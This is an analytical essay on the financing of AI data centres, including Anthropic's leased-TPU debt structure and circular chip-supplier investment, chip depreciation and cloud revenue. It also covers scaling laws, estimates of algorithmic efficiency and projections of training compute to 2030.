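Anthropic has arranged to use more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs without buying them or relying only on its own credit rating to back the debt. According to Epoch AI, a company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion from funds managed by Apollo, from Blackstone and from banks. It uses the money to buy racks of TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

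The lenders hand over the money in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by the summer of 2027. At any time the debt therefore roughly matches the equipment delivered. There are three classes of debt:

| Class | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Order of repayment after a loss | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
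| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom promises to cover what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

If Anthropic defaulted with all the debt outstanding and the racks sold for half their price, or $17.25 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive all the proceeds. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $12.75 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion.

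A2 lenders accept a rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B lenders because they have both Broadcom's guarantee and first claim on the racks. The first claim alone would have lowered their rate, so the guarantee is worth at most 2.75 points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion of A2 debt.

The rent itself is manageable for Anthropic. If the interest rate averages about 6% and equal yearly payments repay everything in five years, the rent has to be at least

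$34.5 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $8.2 billion a year

That is about a fifth of Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate.

Five separate project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power to house racks for Anthropic. They lease the buildings to Fluidstack, which rents out data-centre capacity and supplies Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

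At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% for 378 MW. Google's guarantee starts only when each lease begins, so TeraWulf has to finish the buildings first. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return. The interest rate is two points above the A2 rate despite Google's strength as a guarantor, presumably because the lenders bear the risk of late construction. They also depend on demand lasting longer, since Fluidstack's first lease there runs for ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the TPUs. The building will therefore need new racks or a new tenant halfway through.

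### Suppliers that finance their own customers

In both of Anthropic's deals, a company that profits from the sale of TPUs also guarantees the customer's payments. Nvidia similarly invests in companies that buy its chips. It committed $30 billion to OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 and $3 billion to Meta's share offering in October. Critics call this circular financing, since the supplier's money can come back to it as revenue.

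If OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's $30 billion investment on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would report $30 billion of sales. At a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia would in effect have exchanged chips that cost it about $7.5 billion for shares with a stated value of $30 billion. That could be an excellent bargain if OpenAI succeeds. But the sale would be poor evidence of demand, because OpenAI could buy the chips without finding another investor or a paying user.

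Circular financing also concentrates risk. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose future orders from one of its largest customers and have to pay up to $29 billion in the same year. This would hurt but probably not ruin Broadcom, which earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in one recent quarter.

The profits of cloud companies also depend on the value of their stakes in the laboratories. Amazon's accounts for the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain on its Anthropic investment. A year later it had no similar gain, so its net income fell even though its operating income rose by more than half. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026, partly on SpaceX. Operating income excludes such gains and losses, so it is a better guide than net income to whether the cloud business makes money.

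Some of the boom's financing is circular, with chip suppliers funding their own customers, but its extent matters more than its existence. Nvidia's investment in Meta would cover about eight days of Meta's capital expenditure, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom together may buy up to $5 billion of an offering that has already priced $37.5 billion. Meta would be building even without their money. The AI laboratories are a harder case because Nvidia expects them, with its financial help, to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, and many of the cloud companies' long-term contracts are with the same few customers.

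Lenders committed much of the money for Anthropic's build-out in early 2026, before its revenue surged, according to a case study by Epoch AI. They took on $4.5 billion of risk without a guarantee from Broadcom. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. The companies involved hope to use the same financing structure for more than 20 GW of capacity by 2028, including capacity for OpenAI.

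The conclusion seems right for the near term, but the case is weaker as evidence that investors trust Anthropic. The B lenders provided 13% of the TPU debt. The other 87% is mainly evidence that investors trust Broadcom, and the data-centre loans depend heavily on trust in Google. The amount that guarantors can cover is also limited. If 20 GW cost as much per gigawatt as the first deal and Broadcom guaranteed the same share, its exposure could approach $600 billion, although payments on the earliest leases would reduce it over time.

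### How fast chips lose value

A loan against chips is safe only if the chips hold their value for long enough. The table compares the value of $34.5 billion of racks with the debt left after each of the five equal payments. This illustration assumes that all the racks arrive on one day and that a TPU's resale value falls exactly as fast as new chips improve in performance per dollar. Epoch AI puts that improvement at 30% a year over the long term and 49% a year since 2023.

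| Years since delivery | Debt left ($ billion) | Value if new chips improve 30% a year ($ billion) | Value if they improve 49% a year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 26.5 | 23.2 |
| 2 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 9.3 | 4.7 |

With the slower improvement, a sale would fall short of the debt by less than $2 billion at worst, and the B lenders would absorb the loss. With the faster one, the shortfall would reach $6.4 billion after two years. If the full B class were still outstanding, the B lenders would absorb $4.5 billion of that and Broadcom would pay the rest.

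These numbers understate the lenders' risk. If Anthropic defaulted, it would most likely be during a general slump in demand for AI, when many companies would be selling chips at once. The lenders would then have to sell the racks when they were worth least, which is why Broadcom's guarantee matters so much to them.

Chip life also affects the profits that cloud companies report. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over about six years. If servers and networking make up 65% of $200 billion in spending, this year's purchases will reduce its profits by about $22 billion in each of the next six years. If Alphabet spread the cost over three years, the charge would be $43 billion a year. The difference is 13% of Alphabet's current operating income, and every further year of purchases would add to it. Investors such as Michael Burry argue that three or four years is the realistic life.

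So far, market prices support the longer estimate. FactSet finds that rental rates and second-hand prices have held up well for Nvidia's A100 and H100, which came out three to six years ago. But it attributes this partly to the current shortage, so old chips could lose value quickly once new ones are plentiful.

In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach makes a stronger claim for the rapid ageing of chips, based on Epoch AI's finding that the cost of inference falls 50-fold to 200-fold a year. This is the wrong measure of how fast chips age, because much of the fall comes from better software and smaller models, which also run on old chips and can make them more useful.

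### Will revenue cover the cost?

The simplest argument that the build-out is a bubble is that investment is growing much faster than sales. In 2025, revenue at the four companies grew by an average of 16.5% and capital expenditure by 60%, according to Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026). Dubach adds that direct AI revenue covers only about 15% of AI capital expenditure. He cites David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, who calculates that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its spending but earns $50 to $100 billion.

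The 15% figure overstates the problem because it compares one year of revenue with the full cost of equipment that lasts several years. A fairer comparison uses the yearly cost from the model described earlier, which is about 22% of the purchase price, or 34% if the computing equipment lasts only three years.

Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend a combined $420 billion or so in 2026. If three-quarters of that is for AI, the new capacity will cost them roughly $70 billion a year, or $108 billion a year if the equipment lasts only three years. In the third quarter, cloud revenue rose from a year earlier by $13 billion at Amazon and $15.6 billion at Google. Together, those increases equal about $114 billion in added revenue at an annual rate.

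Cloud revenue is growing about fast enough to pay for the new equipment, but the margin is thin. Some of the added revenue is unrelated to AI, and some of Google's comes from selling TPUs rather than renting out capacity. The revenue also has to cover other costs. But much of the equipment bought in 2026 is not yet running, so it has not earned anything. Cloud profits are also rising, even after depreciation. Google Cloud's operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion.

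The financing is vulnerable because a large part of the demand for cloud companies' AI capacity comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI still covers about half of its costs with investors' money. If those investors withdrew, cloud companies' revenue would fall, but their rent, interest and depreciation would continue.

### How investors reacted in 2026

Shareholders became more nervous in the autumn. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, the day after its results, erasing about $500 billion of market value in the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after it reported. Technology shares dropped sharply again on 5 November.

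Investors were reacting to more than spending. Google's search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and Alphabet's profit also missed forecasts. Microsoft's shares rose by about 4% after it reported positive free cash flow and 48% growth at its cloud business, Azure, even though it also plans to spend $170 billion in 2026. Investors evidently still accepted AI spending, but they were harder on companies that had run short of cash while an older business slowed.

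Lenders have been calmer, though there are some signs of weakening demand. Amazon offered $25 billion of bonds shortly before July and received orders for 2.5 times that amount, compared with 3.2 times for a sale in March. On 26 October, SpaceX announced that an affiliate of Apollo would buy AI chips and servers and lease them to it, with about $40 billion of principal to repay. The deal has the same basic structure as Anthropic's and is slightly larger. Private lenders were therefore still willing to finance chips a few days before Alphabet's shares fell. Anthropic's listing succeeded three weeks later.

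These events support Epoch AI's view that capital is available. But no large borrower has missed a payment and chips are still scarce, so they don't show whether capital would stay available under real pressure. In the short term, falling share prices are more likely to make capital more expensive than to cut it off. After a 13% fall in its share price, Alphabet has to issue 15% more shares to raise the same amount through its gradual sale. One investment manager told CNA that a capital expenditure plan of $300 billion for 2027 could scare investors now that Alphabet's free cash flow is negative.

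## How more compute leads to more capable models

Investors are paying for data centres because they expect more compute to keep producing better models. The oldest evidence for this expectation comes from pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Researchers score the predictions with a number called loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over a large sample of text.

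### Scaling laws

Loss falls as a power of the compute that goes into training. Kaplan and colleagues described this pattern for language models in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues revised it in 2022. A common form of the law is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

In the equation L = E + A·C^(−α), L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer uses, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers find A and the exponent α by fitting the curve to a series of training runs. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the rest of the loss, L − E, by 10^(−α).

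In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 on small models, with an irreducible loss of 1.9. Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.154, but they used different text and divided it into tokens differently. The table applies both exponents to a model that starts with a loss of 2.9.

| Increase in compute | Loss if α = 0.093 | Loss if α = 0.154 |
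|---|---|---|
| None | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.60 |
| 100-fold | 2.55 | 2.39 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.43 | 2.25 |

A tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of the reducible loss with the lower exponent and 30% with the higher one. With the lower exponent, the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 5.5% to 6.7%, and no amount of compute could raise it above 15%. These gains are small but regular enough for a developer to estimate the results of a large training run from smaller ones.

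Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups disagreed about how to use extra compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text, so a developer can increase either. Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing text more slowly than parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. Later researchers traced the disagreement partly to the small models Kaplan's group had tested.

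Developers have since moved away from Hoffmann's rule as well. It gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a laboratory also has to pay for inference, which costs less with a smaller model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" relative to the rule, meaning that developers train a smaller model on far more text than the rule calls for.

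Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but customers pay for what the model can do. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests whether more pre-training also improves benchmark scores. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. Meta's methods are unlikely to have changed much in that time, so the differences in the models' scores mostly reflect compute. GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as the Llama trend predicts. But GPT-4.5 came out about two years after GPT-4, so better methods could have hidden a modest fall in the returns to compute.

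### The growth of training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4-fold to 6-fold), or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 24 times as much as GPT-4 used 28 months earlier. The largest run therefore grew by an average of 3.9-fold a year over that period, a little more slowly than the trend.

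Developers achieved this growth with more chips, better chips and longer runs. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the number of chips is probably the most important of the three since 2018. The growth rates from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 1.6-fold a year for both the number of chips and the performance of each, allow a rough division:

5 ÷ (1.6 × 1.6) ≈ 2.0

Longer training runs can explain only part of the remaining factor of 2. GPT-4's run took 90 to 100 days, and if runs had doubled in length every year since its release, Grok 4's would have lasted about 16 months. Developers may also have kept their chips busier or used a larger share of their biggest systems for a single run. The factor of 2 is itself approximate, because the two sets of growth rates cover different systems and periods.

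There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Some estimates for 2025 models are little more than guesses. Epoch AI marks its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 as speculative and gives a likely range of 0.5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶. A laboratory may therefore have completed a larger training run than Grok 4's without outsiders being able to measure it.

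The hardware exists for a training run much larger than Grok 4's. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the capacity of Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e, although it has also published a figure of 1.11 million. At 35% of peak speed, 1.5 million H100e can perform about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At that rate, the whole site could repeat Grok 4's training in about 11 days, or complete a run about nine times as large in 100 days.

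### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and experiments

Laboratories have found other ways to use compute to make models more capable. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that makes a model better at particular kinds of task. Then they learned to make much better use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

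Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses illustrative costs to show how new post-training methods could reduce OpenAI's spending. A model like GPT-4.5 might need $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance after only $20 million of pre-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninth of the original cost.

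OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough problems to train on, and that competitors were pressing it to release something. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4.

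OpenAI's total computing capacity grew more than fourfold in 2025, so GPT-5's smaller final training run did not mean that the company was using less compute.

The saving was partly a one-off. By one estimate, laboratories could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and any further increase would noticeably raise the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction because there is no estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

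Reasoning also uses more compute after training, because a model can produce more intermediate steps before answering. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) credits this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, and adds that larger pre-training runs still improve models. Longer reasoning takes little compute to introduce but a lot to use, since a model that writes ten times as many tokens needs roughly ten times as much compute for every question.

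Laboratories find such methods through experiments, which already take most of their research compute. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Laboratories therefore have to test promising ideas on expensive runs. Research also uses more inference than it used to. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently doubled about every month.

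### How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If it triples in a year, a training run can match what took three times as much compute a year earlier. Researchers often multiply the two kinds of growth to get effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in efficiency since a reference date

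In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold in hardware, 2.5-fold in investment and 3-fold in efficiency to get combined growth of 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10-fold. Anthropic has used a similar calculation to explain one of its safety thresholds, which depends on whether AI doubles the pace of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the arithmetic: if compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined growth is 9-fold, and two years of progress in one year would be 81-fold.

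The efficiency estimate is the weak part of these calculations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to pre-training results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a combined score from many benchmarks. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. The table shows these estimates alongside two experimental results. Most of the figures come from a list in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

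| Source | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model, pre-training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | Catching up, median result | 16-fold | |
| MIRI | Catching up, author's forecast for the next year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
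| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The highest estimates measure catching up to the frontier, which is easier than advancing it. A company that is catching up knows what is possible, can copy published methods, and can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation looks like a gain in efficiency because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which somebody had to pay for.

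When data are sparse, differences between laboratories can also look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A 5-fold efficiency gain every month would amount to a 244 million-fold gain in a year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI and xAI had different methods all along. Many statistical models assume that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of improvement could therefore be as much as nine times slower than one published estimate. Benchmark-based estimates can also exaggerate efficiency gains because developers can tune models to the benchmarks.

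Agreement between estimates of algorithmic progress can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first describes pre-training compute, the second is Dario Amodei's guess, and the third comes from the prices of openly available models after allowing for cheaper hardware. They could easily have differed, so their similarity is weak evidence that any of them is right.

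Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on two of the estimates in the table, estimates that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the gain is between 2-fold and 50-fold. With training compute growing 5-fold a year, a 3-fold efficiency gain implies 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, and a 10-fold gain implies 50-fold growth. Over three years, effective compute would grow about 3,400-fold at the lower rate and 125,000-fold at the higher one. Growth in effective compute is therefore too uncertain to use as a measurement, whereas physical compute is known to within a factor of about two.

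### Do efficiency gains depend on compute?

Multiplying compute by efficiency treats them as separate causes of progress, which is correct only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing transformers, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory) networks that transformers replaced after 2017.

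To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's loss falls with a larger exponent, so its advantage grows with scale. If the old method has exponent α₁ and the new one α₂, the saving at compute C is proportional to

C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

An improvement that leaves a model's scaling exponent unchanged reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Removing four later improvements from a modern transformer hardly changed its exponent. Together, all the minor improvements measured reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

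Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the results account for a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Saving in compute | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of text and parameters | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | No |

The two gains that grow with scale make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress since 2012 might be just 20-fold. If so, small developers have gained much less from the same published ideas than large ones.

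The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. In a series of ever larger modern transformers that differ only in size, efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a slightly simpler transformer.

The experiments by Gundlach's group are the best evidence that part of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really growth in compute, but they were tiny. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 result extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found changes in the exponents to be negligible, but its data came from published models. Newer models are usually larger, so a statistical fit cannot easily separate the effect of a better method from that of a larger run. Experiments can separate the two, which is a reason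 to trust Gundlach's group on the direction of the effect, if not on its size at today's scale.

Better data may explain much of the rest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers gained mostly by replacing raw web text with carefully filtered and synthetic text. Patel and Han tested this by training models with different combinations of designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest design cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it only about 15-fold, not 44-fold (12 × 3.7), because the gains overlapped.

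Patel and Han warn that the balance may differ at the scale of Grok 4's training run, which was 50 million times larger than theirs. Mediocre text that would waste a small model's capacity does less harm to a large model. Many design improvements also make large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit.

A simple model shows what dependence on scale would mean for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual formula, capability = A × T, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, with an extreme alternative:

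capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both equal 100, so capability is 10,000. If researchers improved the algorithms tenfold, the usual formula would give 100,000, but the alternative would still give 10,000 because there is too little compute to use the improvements. If compute also grew tenfold, both formulas would give 1 million. The paper also offers a less pessimistic reading of Gundlach's results. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to grow, and they might find other kinds of methods if compute stopped growing.

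A second reason efficiency gains could depend on compute is that researchers need it to find them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether research labour could replace compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies shift from labour to compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute. An elasticity above 1 means that each can largely replace the other, while one near 0 means that more researchers achieve little without more compute.

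Whitfill and Wu's result depended on how they counted compute. Using total research compute, they found an elasticity of 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its largest models, the figure was −0.10, effectively zero. The second approach seems more realistic, since experiments need more compute as models grow, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of their second calculation, which may have produced part of the result. The one-third assumption also fits poorly with Denain and Wu's finding that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. With these problems and only 27 observations, the study does not settle the question.

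### Do laboratories with more compute have better models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, because any single one soon becomes too easy. Ho and colleagues developed its method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The method takes no account of dates or compute, so a relation between compute and capability cannot be a product of the method itself.

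The best models improved by a steady 0.55 units a year on the original scale while training compute multiplied. This is roughly what scaling laws would suggest, since they predict that capability rises by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. But compute, capability and the number of researchers all rose throughout the period, so the match is weak evidence that more compute caused the improvement.

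Changes in the pace of progress are more informative, but they match growth in compute less closely. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the index (which uses a different scale) has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. Over the same period, the computing power of chips sold grew much more slowly than in 2023. Final training runs were not growing quickly either. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. New methods explain the acceleration better than larger runs do. However, laboratories' total compute was still growing several-fold a year, and the new methods gave them more ways to use it.

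OpenAI's models show both effects. On the original scale, ten times the pre-training compute and two years of better methods raised the score from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Better post-training then raised it to 2.65 for GPT-5, with a smaller final training run.

Ranking the laboratories by compute is a poor way to tell whose models are best. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Anthropic led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, which was a three-month lead given that OpenAI's capacity was growing 4.5-fold a year. Two points on the index equals about two months of progress. The lead in compute is therefore consistent with the lead on the index, but the difference in scores is too small to show that compute caused it.

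The largest training runs have not reliably produced the best models. SpaceXAI carried out the largest known run, although it had the least compute of the five leading laboratories at the end of 2025. Its Grok 4 model scored 2.51, below GPT-5. Meta used more than three times GPT-4's training compute for Llama 4 Behemoth, but the model did not clearly beat its competitors.

Smaller developers follow the leaders closely with much less compute, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that more compute leads to more capable models. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In 2025, OpenAI was spending on R&D compute at about 25 times Z.ai's rate. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI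 expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer.

These cases show that a company does not need the most compute to match last year's best model. They are much weaker evidence about who can build next year's, because followers benefit from the leaders' experiments and can train on the outputs of the leaders' models. The controlled comparisons are more convincing evidence of how compute affects capability. When Meta and Gundlach's group trained similar models at different sizes, more compute gave better results, and no comparable experiment found the opposite.

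### The rising cost of each gain

Sceptics accept that scaling works but doubt that it is worth the price. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that each further gain costs far more than the last. The scaling law supports his argument, because halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about 90 times as much if the exponent α is 0.154 and 1,700 times as much if it is 0.093. Each further halving multiplies the compute by the same factor again.

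Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than training compute because chips have become cheaper. If both trends continued, a developer would need 2.8 to 4.6 years to halve the reducible loss, and the cost of a training run would rise 33-fold to 330-fold in that time. Starting from Grok 4, which cost around $500 million to train, a run at the end of that period would cost $17 billion to $165 billion.

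Loss may be a poor measure of a model's value. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An increase of 0.55 units in the capability score, one year's progress, corresponded to a time horizon 7.6 times as long. Steady growth in the score therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, which may matter more to buyers. However, this relation could weaken for longer tasks, and a task that takes a person seven times as long is not necessarily worth seven times as much.

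Developers can also reduce the cost of each gain by improving their methods. If efficiency tripled each year while compute grew 5-fold, effective compute would grow 90-fold in 1.7 years, rather than 2.8 years with compute growth alone. Better methods would help less if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because developers would then get the largest efficiency gains only as long as they kept paying for larger runs. Reasoning also only partly solves the problem, since the extra compute has to be paid for each time the model is used.

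The steady rise of the capabilities index through 2026 does not settle the dispute, because Ord's argument is about the cost of progress. Progress can continue at the same speed as long as somebody is willing to pay several times more each year.

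## Projections of compute growth to 2030

Forecasters project compute either by measuring a past growth rate and extending it, or by estimating how much of each input (chips, power, data, money) could exist by a given year and which would run out first. An extended trend is easy to check against events but doesn't show when growth will stop. Estimating limits can show that, but it requires many assumptions, and the forecaster may leave out the limit that matters most.

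### Extending the trend

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* takes xAI's Colossus as it stood in March 2025 and extends the growth rates of 2019 to 2025:

| Date | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (actual) | 200,000 | 300 MW | 7 |
| June 2026 | 300,000 | 600 MW | 14 |
| June 2027 | 500,000 | 1 GW | 25 |
| June 2028 | 800,000 | 2 GW | 50 |
| June 2029 | 1.3 million | 5 GW | 100 |
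| June 2030 | 2 million | 9 GW | 200 |

The leading system of 2030 would have the 16-bit computing power of about 20 million H100s. Its buildings would add roughly $90 billion to the cost. It would use two million chips, between 1% and 27% of that year's AI chip production, depending on how fast production grows. The paper considers both the chips and the money attainable. The required 9 GW of power looks harder to obtain, because it equals the output of nine nuclear reactors and no industrial site has ever used that much. The paper expects developers to respond by spreading training runs over several sites.

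So far the largest sites are slightly ahead of this path. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the record would have been about 600,000 H100e in late May 2026 and 920,000 in November. Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 in late May, and Colossus 2 had 1.11 million in November. The paper counts 16-bit operations and Epoch AI counts 8-bit ones, but the figures are comparable because most recent chips, like the H100, double their speed at 8 bits. Power is further ahead, since New Carlisle already had 910 MW in March 2026.

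Epoch AI projects that Google's Goodnight site will take the record in October 2027 with 2 million H100e. That is almost exactly the path's value for that month, so the record's lead over the path should temporarily disappear. If Meta's Hyperion then opens on time with 3.7 million H100e, the record would need to only about double each year to reach 20 million by June 2030.

The projection depends heavily on the period used to estimate the trend, however. Extending Epoch AI's 3.3-fold trend for the largest site since August 2024 to the same month gives more than 90 million H100e. After four years, the two projections for the same kind of data centre differ almost fivefold. The slower one is more credible because it rests on six years of data instead of two, and because the sites now under construction already fall short of the faster one.

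### Epoch AI's limits, two years on

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, is the best-known attempt to estimate the limits directly. It asks how large a single training run each input would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
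| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Together, these limits allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI therefore concluded that training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year through the decade, which would bring it to that size. It expected power to limit growth first, followed by chips.

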